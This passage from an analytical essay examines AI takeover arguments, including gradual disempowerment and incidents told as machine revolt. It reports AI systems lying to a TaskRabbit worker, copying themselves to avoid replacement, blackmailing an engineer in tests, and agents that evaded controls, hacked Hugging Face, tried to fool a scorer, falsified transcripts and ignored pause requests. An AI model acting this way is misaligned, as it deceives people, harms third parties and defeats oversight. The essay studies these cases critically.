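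"Gradual Disempowerment" is the fullest theory so far of how humans could lose control gradually. Kaczynski's passage on dependence and Moravec's argument about markets each contain part of it, but neither explains why institutions treated people well in the first place.

The argument first circulated among AI researchers, and one version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, appeared at a leading machine-learning conference in 2025. It then reached a wider audience through newsletters and podcasts. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz told his readers that he expects gradual disempowerment even if developers solve alignment, unless something more dramatic goes wrong first, and that people would probably not survive it for long. *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays by Drago and Laine (2025), makes a similar case and compares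 AI with oil. Drago and Laine told members of the forum LessWrong that they had written it mainly for readers elsewhere.

### An economy that can do without workers

Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American GDP, and pay for work has stayed near 60 per cent of GDP for more than a century. People earn money by being useful and spend it on what they want, so companies produce what people want. In an example from Kulveit and colleagues, farmers, hauliers and baristas work mostly for their own gain, and a customer gets a cup of coffee because she has earned the money to pay them.

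Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to more complex work. AI may be able to do that work too. A company that insisted on human decisions would then lose business to faster rivals. Software is also cheap to copy, and employers pay no minimum wage or social security contributions for it. A student who expects AI to do a job soon has less reason to spend years training for it, and the resulting shortage of trained people gives employers another reason to automate.

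In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people grow richer but have less influence. If people's incomes doubled while the economy grew twentyfold, their share of all income would fall to a tenth of what it had been. In the harsher outcome, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some people cannot afford necessities, as in the market Moravec describes.

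### A culture that can spread without people

Kulveit and colleagues describe beliefs, customs and works of art as competing to spread. A recipe spreads because it feeds people, and a creed that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them, which has limited how harmful a successful idea can be. AI systems can now write, pass on and read material themselves, so an idea could in principle spread among them even if it harmed people.

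Their example is Sydney, a moody, manipulative character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted in early 2023. Users posted the conversations, newspapers reported them, and the text became part of the training data for later models. Models from other companies can now slip into the same character after a few lines of prompting. Models evidently reproduce Sydney easily, but the character first spread because it fascinated people. Companies now usually adjust their public models to prevent it, so the episode also shows people noticing a problem and correcting it.

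Human culture could thrive and still lose its influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever but whose cultures are marginal in the countries where they live. AI companions could speed up this loss of influence because they offer more patience and affection than most people can get from one another.

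### A state that can do without citizens

Kulveit and colleagues argue that public schools and political rights came about partly because rulers needed taxes, soldiers and educated workers. If the state harms the population too badly, its own forces may overthrow it or stand aside while others do.

AI could weaken each of these constraints. A government could live on taxes from AI companies, watch the population with automated surveillance and defend itself with autonomous weapons. It would have respectable reasons for each step. Rival states would be doing the same, and replacing officials with software would save money and reduce bribery.

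Elections might continue throughout. Ministers would ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to word them, and the laws might become so complex that citizens would need AI to understand them. Crime might fall and public services might improve, but protest would lose its influence because the government could predict it and would no longer need the protesters' cooperation.

Whether the loss is permanent depends mostly on the change in the state. People who have lost their jobs can still vote for a reversal or refuse to obey, but refusing achieves little against an army of machines. Somebody still gives that army its orders, though, so this part of the argument leads more naturally to the junta scenario than to machine rule.

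### How one loss speeds up another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the influence these systems have on one another can work against people as easily as it can protect them. People usually expect governments to regulate markets and public opinion to restrain governments. For decades, though, tobacco companies used their profits to shape both the law and public attitudes to smoking. Similarly, a company that replaces its staff with AI can spend some of the extra profit on lobbying and publicity. Weaker rules then let it replace more staff, which gives it more money to spend on influence.

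Even a sensible remedy can make people more vulnerable. If wages collapse and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income, citizens will rely for their living on a state that no longer needs their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, since people's welfare then depends on the goodwill of a government that is also under pressure to automate.

### Why obedient machines would not be enough

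People could lose control even if every AI system followed its instructions. For example, two insurance companies might use AI to decide claims, and each could pay staff to review the decisions. The table gives invented figures for the first company's yearly profit, in millions.

| | Rival keeps human review | Rival drops human review |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps human review | 10 | 6 |
| Company drops human review | 12 | 8 |

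Whatever the rival does, the company earns 2 million more by dropping the review. The rival faces the same choice, so both drop it and each earns 8 million instead of 10, even though both AI systems have followed their instructions perfectly. Competition forces the companies to pass the savings on to customers, but they still pay for the mistakes.

Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning each system with its owner's wishes would not be enough to prevent gradual disempowerment, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it. They suggest mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, taxes on AI revenue, limits on what AI systems may own, and AI delegates that would argue for people's interests. They expect restrictions to help only temporarily, because any company or country that evaded them would gain an advantage.

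But a law requiring both insurers to keep the review would leave both better off. Governments have solved many problems of this kind, such as factory safety, where no owner wanted to bear the cost alone. These problems are harder to solve between countries, because they have no common government to pass such a law.

### The comparison with oil

The theory's closest historical parallel is the rentier state, which funds itself mainly from a resource such as oil and needs little tax from its citizens. Drago and Laine argue that AI could put every government in this position. A state that earned its money from AI companies would get no financial return on schools, hospitals or roads for ordinary people, and companies would have no reason to pay those people. They expect the effect to be stronger than with oil, because oil runs out and takes workers to extract.

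Their own examples show that oil money does not determine how a government behaves. They quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had autocratic rulers and broadly similar resource income, a little over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences partly to whether rulers feared a revolt. Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, put the money into a fund now worth more than $300,000 per inhabitant.

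Drago and Laine think that strong democratic institutions are the best protection, and that autocrats with AI surveillance would have less reason to fear revolt. The oil comparison supports both claims. It is weaker evidence that established democracies would abandon their people, because Norway did not do so even when it had the oil money to.

### How much governments depend on workers

Tax figures give a rough measure of this dependence. According to the OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025), the organisation's 38 members, most of them rich countries, collected taxes worth an average of 33.7 per cent of GDP in 2023. Social security contributions brought in 8.8 per cent of GDP, personal income tax 8.2 per cent and payroll taxes 0.5 per cent.

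Some income tax falls on pensions, investments and self-employment. In *Disentangling personal income tax revenue*, the OECD (2025) separated these sources in 29 countries and found that income tax raised 8.6 per cent of GDP, about 70 per cent of which (6.0 per cent of GDP) came from employees' pay. If the same share holds for all 38 OECD members, income tax on employees' pay raises 5.7 per cent of GDP. Adding social contributions and payroll taxes gives 15 per cent of GDP, about 45 per cent of all tax. The figure is approximate because it leaves out income tax on the self-employed but includes their social contributions.

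The right-hand column below is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes labour income falls by half while GDP, tax rates, consumer spending and revenue from every other tax stay the same.

| Source of revenue | 2023, per cent of GDP | Illustration: labour income halves |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on work | 15.0 | 7.5 |
| Taxes on goods and services | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| Corporate income tax | 3.8 | 3.8 |
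| Everything else | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Total | 33.7 | 26.2 |

The government would lose more than a fifth of its revenue. About two-thirds of the rest would still come from taxes on work and on goods and services, so it could hardly ignore its citizens. If people with lower wages also bought half as much, revenue would fall further, to 21 per cent of GDP.

The government would have to triple corporate tax revenue, from 3.8 to 11.3 per cent of GDP, to restore the original total from companies alone. This is possible in principle, since the income workers lost would have gone to company owners. Companies would then pay about a third of all tax. According to Drago and Laine, oil supplies about 30 per cent of state revenue in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. On this measure, the average OECD government would be closer to Norway than to Saudi Arabia even if labour income halved. It would also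 still need people's votes, and it would need people as soldiers and officials unless machines had taken over those jobs too.

### Owners, voters and honest assistants

The most detailed reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, is a set of rough notes whose author spent a couple of days on the paper. It argues that people who lose their wages keep their property. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn wages, governments can tax those wages at more than 50 per cent and give the money to people. Competition also doesn't force anyone to let AI systems own property, because an owner can leave a business entirely to AI and still keep the profits.

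This exposes a gap in the economic argument, but it reassures only people who own assets, and most people live mainly on their wages. Ownership may not preserve power either. Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay by Beren Millidge on England's landed aristocracy, which had most of the wealth and political influence at the start of the Industrial Revolution and lost much of its power to entrepreneurs. But many of those families stayed rich, so the example is better evidence for a relative loss of power than for destitution.

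Voters could make up for unequal ownership by redistributing the profits. State pensions already show that people can be protected for reasons other than their usefulness. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that this shifts the burden of protecting people to the state. This objection is strongest once a government could ignore an election without fearing strikes or mutiny, so the safest time to secure such payments is before then.

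Aligned assistants could also warn people about what was happening. According to the notes, it is hard to see how the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would lose power if truthful, highly capable assistants told them it was about to happen. The group would be small enough to reach an agreement, and its members would deal with one another repeatedly. Repeated dealings would help the insurers too. An insurer that drops its review gains 2 million in the first year, but if its rival then does the same, the first insurer earns 2 million less in every later year than if both had kept the review. Keeping the review is more profitable if each company cares about those later years and can see what the other is doing.

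Much depends on what "aligned" means. An assistant that does what its user wants may help him win a contract, flatter him or confirm what he already believes. The notes describe a future in which companies sell subtly flattering assistants, customers adopt ideas that justify their use of AI, and those who insist on the truth become a shrinking minority. An assistant that reliably protected humanity's long-term interests could prevent this, but nobody knows how to build one, and customers might not choose it.

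Another objection in the notes is that handing decisions to AI need not be a loss. People are often selfish and incompetent, and an aligned system could get them more of what they want, much as a good surgeon does for a patient. This is a fair correction to the paper, provided that people can still dismiss the system.

The notes conclude that the most convincing versions of the theory either involve misaligned AI or leave a small elite in charge. Their author guesses that everyone losing power even though alignment is solved is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The distinction is sound, because Kulveit and colleagues explain well how most people could lose their influence but say much less about how the last few powerful people would lose theirs.

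### Whether people were ever in control

Another objection is that nobody controls markets, bureaucracies or cultures now, so people have little control to lose. Kulveit and colleagues accept part of this. They claim only that institutions broadly give people what they want, and cite human trafficking, genocide and the seizure of property as failures. But they argue that institutions that depended on people eventually collapsed if they did not meet basic human needs, and that AI could remove this limit.

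Plantation owners depended completely on the labour of enslaved people, yet denied them almost every right for centuries. Being needed gives people bargaining power only if they can strike, migrate or vote. The theory that institutions treat people well because they need them is therefore more convincing for free workers in democracies, who have that power and could lose it, than as a general rule.

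### Resistance and the problem of refutation

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that society in these scenarios slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the loss of control worse, but leave out feedback that would slow it down, such as protest, political movements and conflict. Jedlička considers this a form of technological determinism. People respond to what they think is coming as well as to what has happened. Customers who expect a bank to fail, for example, can make it fail by withdrawing their money. He thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause major social conflict before such AI exists.

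The paper does discuss whether people would notice and coordinate, but mainly to explain why they might fail. Jedlička is right that this emphasis makes the outcome look more certain than it is. But resistance doesn't guarantee a good result. Workers resisted many earlier machines and lost, and a conflict over AI could persuade governments to automate their police sooner. If AI spreads slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, opponents would have more time to organise.

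The theory is also hard to refute because relative disempowerment is compatible with growth, low crime and satisfied customers, as well as with poverty and repression. Some of its supporters have made more definite claims. Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2024 forecast by Andrew Critch, who gave a 40 per cent chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI between 2030 and 2040 in a way that led to human extinction. By 2040, people will at least know whether such a handover has taken place.

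### What people have handed over so far

Employment figures so far count against large-scale replacement of human workers. The OECD (2026) reported in July that employment across its member countries had reached an all-time high and should keep growing in 2026 and 2027, although real wages in about a third of them were still lower than five years earlier. PACE, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, notes that employment has grown in the occupations most exposed to AI. But these totals could hide losses among particular groups, such as young people looking for a first job.

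Governments are not becoming less dependent on workers either. Higher labour taxes helped to push tax revenue across the OECD to a record 34.1 per cent of GDP in 2024, according to its annual revenue statistics. The OECD's *Taxing Wages 2026* reports that the tax burden on a single worker with average pay rose in 24 of the 38 OECD countries in 2025 and fell in 11. However, in 19 of the 29 countries with figures, employees' pay supplied a smaller share of income tax in 2023 than in 2011. Most of that period came before chatbots were widely used, so AI is unlikely to be the main cause. The OECD's *Financing of Social Protection* (2026) lists shrinking working-age populations and technology that might replace workers as possible threats to labour tax revenue, and describes the effects of AI on jobs and wages as uncertain.

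Delegation is harder to measure than employment. A company that uses a chatbot to draft letters counts as a user of AI even though it has handed over no decisions. AI companies have gone further than most, with AI doing much of their coding, roughly as *AI 2027* predicted. But the theory is about who makes the decisions, and an AI that writes code to someone else's plan is not deciding what to build.

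Kulveit and colleagues propose several measures that come closer: the share of major company decisions made mainly by AI systems, how much money those systems spend without supervision, and their role in lawmaking and the security forces. They also propose tracking labour's share of GDP, although it could fall simply because human owners were earning more.

Attempts to reverse a handover would test the theory more directly. The Swedish payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant did the work of 700 customer-service agents, and a year later it was recruiting people again because quality had suffered. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which used simple automation rather than modern AI, wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients before legal challenges ended it. That took years, but courts, journalists and voters supported the recipients. The theory will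 look weaker if companies and governments can keep taking decisions back in this way as AI improves, and stronger if they try and find that they no longer have the staff or the legal power, or that their rivals would ruin them if they did.

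## The TaskRabbit story and the 2026 incidents: real events told as machine revolt

Since 2023, people who warn of machine dominance have cited not only imagined futures but also things AI systems have actually done, mostly in safety tests, which they describe as the first signs of a revolt. A real event is better evidence than an imagined one, but only if the account includes what people did as well as what the machine did.

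### The TaskRabbit story

The historian Yuval Noah Harari has told the best-known of these stories on American television and in the New York Times. In his autumn 2024 version, OpenAI tested its model GPT-4 on captchas, the puzzles of warped letters that websites use to block bots. GPT-4 could not solve them, so it went to TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asked a worker to solve them. The worker asked whether he was dealing with a robot. GPT-4 replied that it was not a robot but had a vision impairment, and the worker helped. Harari concluded that AI could already manipulate people.

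Science writer Amanda Gefter's Quanta Magazine essay *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), also published in Nautilus, compares this version with the experiment's transcripts. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose testing team later became METR, ran the experiment for OpenAI.

| Harari's version | The transcripts |
|---|---|
| OpenAI gave GPT-4 captchas to solve. | Researchers told GPT-4 to hire someone to open an account for it with 2Captcha, a captcha-solving service. |
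| GPT-4 found a website where it could hire people. | Researchers told it to use TaskRabbit and supplied an account, a credit card and the name "Mary Brown". |
| GPT-4 dealt with the worker. | Researchers dealt with the website on its behalf, and gave it a hint when it lost track of the task. |
| GPT-4 lied about its eyesight. | It did, and it made up the excuse itself. |

Harari's version closely follows the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI's 2023 document on the model's testing, which leaves out the instructions and the human help. The system card also reports that early versions of GPT-4 were ineffective at copying themselves and acquiring resources without help, which matters more for judging the risk of a takeover than one lie does.

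Gefter explains the lie as the kind of text a language model is built to produce, since the internet is full of complaints about captchas from people with poor sight. That explains why GPT-4 chose this excuse, but not why it decided to make one up. According to the system card, when the researchers asked GPT-4 to reason aloud, it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. The episode is therefore evidence that a model could deceive a stranger when people gave it a task and a false identity, but not that GPT-4 would have looked for someone to deceive.

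Gefter found a similar gap in a story told by Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. In a London lecture in July 2025, Hinton described a chatbot that had copied itself to another server when researchers were about to replace it, and said that it "really doesn't want to be shut down". Gefter looked up transcripts from Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. The researchers had told the chatbot that it must promote renewable energy at all costs and that nothing else mattered. They then gave it a company email explaining that it would be replaced because the company had dropped this goal, and describing how it could copy itself.

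Hinton told Gefter that he had relied on a paragraph in a different company's system card. He also gave her the familiar argument that an agent must survive to achieve almost any goal. Apollo's instructions do not refute that argument, because it also starts with a goal that people supply. But because of those instructions, the test is a poor guide to what a chatbot does when nobody has told it that one goal outweighs everything else.

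### The Hugging Face break-in

Three months after Gefter's essay appeared, OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called the flag. OpenAI meant most of the agents to work alone and without internet access, but many found ways to exchange messages and get online, and then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No researcher had told them to do this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they obtained login credentials and a limited amount of private data. They later gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not detect its agents' activity until 19 July.

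OpenAI asked two AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files to an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. They divided up the work, and one agent sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments during the periods when it was active. Some agents ran experiments to get information for the others, even though these could have made them fail their own tasks.

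Early accounts described the break-in as an attempt to steal the answers. The day after OpenAI disclosed its involvement, Willison (2026) gave this explanation in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*. Fortune (2026) repeated it a week later and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent he had studied "wasn't trying to break things".

METR came to a different conclusion about the motive. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Most of the agents on the message board had impossible tasks, because nobody could exploit the software in the way the task required. They soon found another way to produce the flag, but they assumed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag they had not captured properly. The agents also looked for ways to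 falsify their transcripts, and METR found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of those it evaluated.

OpenAI says that its scorer did not make this check, so the agents gained nothing from the work. The set of 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 were 22 per cent of the set but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

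METR's finding on motive is the best available, but it has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable". They did not examine the training in which the behaviour first appeared. They also inferred the motive largely from the reasoning that the agents under investigation wrote down as they worked, which may be an incomplete record of what caused their actions.

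### The September warnings

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Fortune (2026), the post had more than 150 million views within two days. Coxon cited general progress as his evidence. In a passage quoted in PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, he predicted systems that could "hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources", and said everyone had witnessed the progress in these areas. Most readers would already have known of an example of hacking from the break-in two months earlier.

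Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) also quotes two of his former colleagues. Evan Hubinger, who had put the risk at more than 10 per cent within a decade, wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years, and that more senior employees were generally more worried. Axios considered it reckless not to take such people seriously, since they see models before the public does, but called their warnings vague and impossible to validate. The break-in is evidence that AI agents can hack, but the warnings include no account of how hacking would lead to everyone's death, the step that critics such as Vermeer dispute.

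Critics also suspect that such warnings help the companies, but Coxon had less to gain than most. He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), used the break-in more directly in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on AI companies to slow the improvement of their models. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warns against racing ahead on AI models*, he wrote that the agents had acted as a "fanatically devoted collective" and sacrificed themselves for the group, and that similar incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He argued that more capable agents that were equally misaligned could have done catastrophic damage. He feared that in six to twelve months such a swarm might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network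 of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

Amodei's description fits METR's finding that some agents put their own tasks at risk for the others, but it does not fit everything in OpenAI's account, which also describes agents that read the message board and refused to join, agents that blocked one another's work, and some that ignored requests to pause. His forecast depends on abilities growing while alignment stays as poor as it was in July. That could happen, but OpenAI says it has already changed its training and monitoring because of the incident. The botnet he describes would be a very expensive disaster, but people could recover from it, so it does not support Coxon's much larger claim.

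Amodei thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to improve alignment. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*, doubts that Amodei's proposals address the danger he describes. Downes cites Anthropic's earlier statement that a pause by one company would only change which company was ahead.

### Three readings of the break-in

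The break-in resembles a story about machines seizing power in several ways. The agents got around the controls, pooled their abilities and tried to hide what they had done. Some stopped working on their own tasks to collect credentials and access that might be useful to the group. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written by one of the investigators in a personal capacity, called it "a major warning shot" that might be the last, and OpenAI has also called it a warning shot. Unlike the machines in such stories, however, the agents had no aim beyond getting a passing score on the test, and OpenAI's account does not describe them resisting when staff began to stop the runs.

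Michael Hiltzik, a columnist at the Los Angeles Times, blames poor human supervision. He argues that OpenAI deliberately switched off the safeguards and that companies left their systems running unattended. He quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who objects to talk of rogue agents escaping from cages and blames "the humans who failed at engineering safe testing conditions".

Much of the evidence supports Hiltzik. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several signs and failed to act on them. A team at OpenAI had noticed the messages and the unauthorised internet access in late May, but the people who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know how significant those signs were. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.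 It also found that its models were more than a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT.

However, Hiltzik goes too far when he says that the bots were "still under their handlers' control". OpenAI could have controlled them, but for about a week it did not know that they had broken into another company. Deciding who is to blame also does not explain why the bots did it. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

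An essay in Breakthrough Journal accepts that the agents were dangerous but sees little evidence that they acted of their own volition. Its authors usually write about environmental policy and say they have no special expertise in AI. They argue that training had rewarded undetected cheating, so the agents learned to cheat and cover it up, and that OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks, huge computing budgets and a poorly secured test environment. The essay points out that software can do terrible damage without being conscious or autonomous.

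OpenAI's investigation supports this account of the training. It found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training had reinforced it. The essay is less convincing when it calls misalignment incoherent on the grounds that people use the term both when a model obeys an instruction to make a bioweapon and when it disobeys an instruction not to hack. The first case is usually called misuse, because the model does what a malicious user intends. In the second, the model does something that neither its makers nor its users intended. The break-in was clearly of the second kind, since some agents wrote that it was probably unauthorised and then carried on.

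| Reading | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Early evidence for seizure | More capable agents will evade controls even with full safeguards, gather access that no task requires, and resist correction. |
| Failure of supervision | Incidents will become rare wherever companies keep safeguards switched on and act on alerts, even as models improve. |
| Dangerous capability without will | Agents will do whatever their training rewarded, so this behaviour will fade if companies stop rewarding it. People who use the agents deliberately will remain a danger. |

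The events of July fit the second and third of these predictions better than the first. According to the essay in Breakthrough Journal, every prominent incident so far has involved models under test, and there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in released models with reasonable safeguards. But even a hundredfold reduction in break-in attempts may leave too many. Suppose, for illustration, that one agent in ten would attempt a break-in without safeguards, and one in a thousand with them. A company running 30,000 agents would still have about 30 attempts, and one success could be enough if that agent told the others how it had got in.

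The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions that would help decide between the readings. METR wants investigators to establish whether agents deceived people, whether they would have gone further in other circumstances, which training produced the behaviour, and whether the planned remedies would remove the cause. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks it doesn't matter whether such hacks come from uncontrollable technology or from negligence, because the danger is real in both cases. That is true for the victims, but the cause matters a great deal to anyone choosing a remedy, because better monitoring would solve a problem of negligence but might only delay a seizure of control.

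### Whether machines have a reason to resist

The break-in weakens the older objection that machines have no reason to resist control because, unlike people, they never evolved a desire to dominate. The agents didn't need that desire to evade their controls. They did so because it seemed to help with a test, much as the agent in the switch-off example resists being switched off to finish its task.

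Mitchell had made a related objection to Gefter a few months earlier, saying that a person fetching a cup of coffee does not try to accumulate all the world's resources or prevent anyone from stopping them, so it is a mistake to assume that an intelligent system would. In July, hundreds of agents did gather other people's credentials for the sake of a test score. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, only about 1,200 joined the message board, and some of those that found it refused to help. The episode is evidence against Mitchell's view if she meant that such behaviour would not happen, but also against the view that any capable agent with a goal must behave this way.

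The incentive behind the behaviour is simple. Suppose an agent gets 1 point for passing a task and *s* points for reporting that it is impossible, and expects to pass with probability *q* if it keeps trying by any means. If it maximises its expected score and faces no penalty for cheating, it will keep trying whenever *q* is greater than *s*.

When *s* is zero, even a one in a thousand chance of fooling the scorer is worth pursuing. If *s* is 0.1, the agent gives up once its chance of success falls below 10 per cent. This would end most hopeless attempts at cheating, but it would also make the agent abandon a legitimate task it had a 5 per cent chance of solving. OpenAI now plans to reward models for recognising broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely, and to judge how they complete a task as well as whether they do.

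In his debate with Russell, LeCun expected designers to make this kind of correction. But an experienced company ran its agents without its usual safeguards and did not notice for weeks what its training was rewarding, so it is unwise to rely on designers to foresee the problem. The break-in is much weaker evidence for the rest of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, because cheating on a test does not show that an agent would try to overthrow anyone.

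### Takeover stories as training text

Some researchers think that AI models misbehave partly because they have learned from stories about misbehaving machines. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text that includes science fiction, film summaries and papers on AI risk. They then train it to act as a helpful assistant, a stage called post-training. If the model is later put in a situation that resembles a familiar plot and that post-training has not prepared it for, it may continue the plot.

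In tests for Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025), models in simulated companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. All of the tests were fictional, and Anthropic had seen no such behaviour in real use. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues write in Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) that they now think the company's safety training at the time left gaps, because it was almost entirely chat and did not cover agents that use tools. They argue that in such a test the model treats its instructions as "the beginning of a dramatic story" and falls back on what it learned about AI characters, most likely from science fiction.

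Their evidence includes a test in which the AI had an opportunity to sabotage research. Claude misbehaved more often when the AI had a different name, which suggests that its safety training was partly tied to the character called Claude. They also trained models on invented stories about AI systems that behave well. This reduced misbehaviour in the tests, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. Training on a larger collection that combined such stories with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

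Other training worked even better. Examples in which the model refused to misbehave cut its average rate of misbehaviour across three tests only from 22 to 15 per cent, but examples in which it also explained its ethical reasons cut it to about 3 per cent. Conversations in which the model advised a user with an ethical dilemma achieved the same result with far less training text.

These results show that good stories can improve a model's behaviour, but not that bad stories caused the problem. That explanation also fits poorly with the 2025 tests, in which Claude misbehaved less when it said it was being tested and more when it said the situation was real. A model that was merely acting out a drama might be expected to do the opposite, though recognising a test may have prompted Claude to follow its safety training.

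The Next Web (2026) says that, on one reading, imitation is the simplest explanation and less mysterious than a model with goals of its own. But it is not much more reassuring, because a company that receives a blackmail message from an AI agent has the same problem whether the agent had a goal or was copying a character.

### What happens when researchers change the text

Researchers can test the idea more directly by training otherwise similar models on different text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a fairly small language model with 6.9 billion parameters. One learned from ordinary web text. For another, they removed most documents that discussed AI or showed intelligent non-human beings in a bad light, such as the murderous computer HAL 9000. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus artificial documents, including news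 articles, research papers and science fiction, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. AI systems behaved badly in the documents for one of these versions and well in those for the other.

They then gave each model 4,174 questions. Each question described a situation and offered one aligned and one misaligned action, and the misaligned action always brought some advantage, such as more resources or avoiding a shutdown. Another AI model wrote the questions from texts on AI safety, including *AI 2027*. In one question, based on Agent-4, the model chooses whether to make its successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The artificial documents covered situations like those in the questions taken from articles, but not like those in the questions taken from textbooks, so the textbook questions test whether the effect carries over to new situations.

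| Training text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing the discussion of AI reduced misaligned choices by 14 to 18 percentage points, which is good evidence that such text influences a model. The filter also removed ordinary writing about AI, so the result does not show how much of the influence came from takeover stories. Even the filtered model chose the misaligned action in almost a third of the article questions, so stories about AI cannot be the only source of the behaviour.

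The evidence that extra stories about bad AI make a model worse is weaker. The rise from 45 to 51 per cent appeared only on questions that resembled the added documents. A model guessing at random would choose the misaligned action half the time, so 51 per cent is about what guessing would produce. The fall to 9 per cent is much harder to explain by chance, and the improvement carried over to the textbook questions.

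Tice and colleagues also gave all four versions the same post-training and an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained on ordinary text still made misaligned choices on 34 per cent of the article questions, against 9 per cent for the one trained with the good examples. But the model trained on extra documents about bad AI now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. They suggest that post-training may correct bad behaviour more easily when a model's earlier training included many examples of it.

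The experiments tested small models on multiple-choice questions, and nobody knows whether the same documents would have changed what OpenAI's agents did in July. OpenAI attributes that behaviour mainly to rewards in training, which could produce cheating even in a model trained without any stories about rebellious machines. The experiments also give writers little reason to stop writing takeover scenarios, because the model that did best was trained on all the ordinary text about AI, and adding good examples to that text worked much better than removing the bad ones.

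## Criticism of the framing: distraction, self-interest and effects on the public

Some critics object to takeover stories solely because of their effects on people. They say the stories draw attention away from harm that AI already does, help the companies that tell them, repeat an old religious pattern and limit what governments consider. Someone could agree with all of this and still think a machine takeover quite likely, so these objections need evidence of their own.

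### Distraction from present harms

In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist and founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute, objected the next month. According to Swoboda and colleagues, she considered such warnings a diversion by the same people who were investing heavily in AI companies. *Nature*'s editors also complained that talk of doomsday encouraged a race between countries and let a narrow group of executives dominate the debate.

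*Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) revived the charge after the September 2026 warnings. Lennard finds the timing suspicious because the executives spoke up just as people of different politics were uniting against data centres and AI in classrooms. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) names fraud, AI-generated child abuse images, copyright breaches and political deepfakes as dangers that need laws now. He doesn't accuse Coxon or Hubinger of bad faith, but he cites Jack Stilgoe, a science policy researcher who thinks that talk of extinction may create a smokescreen whether or not anyone intends it to.

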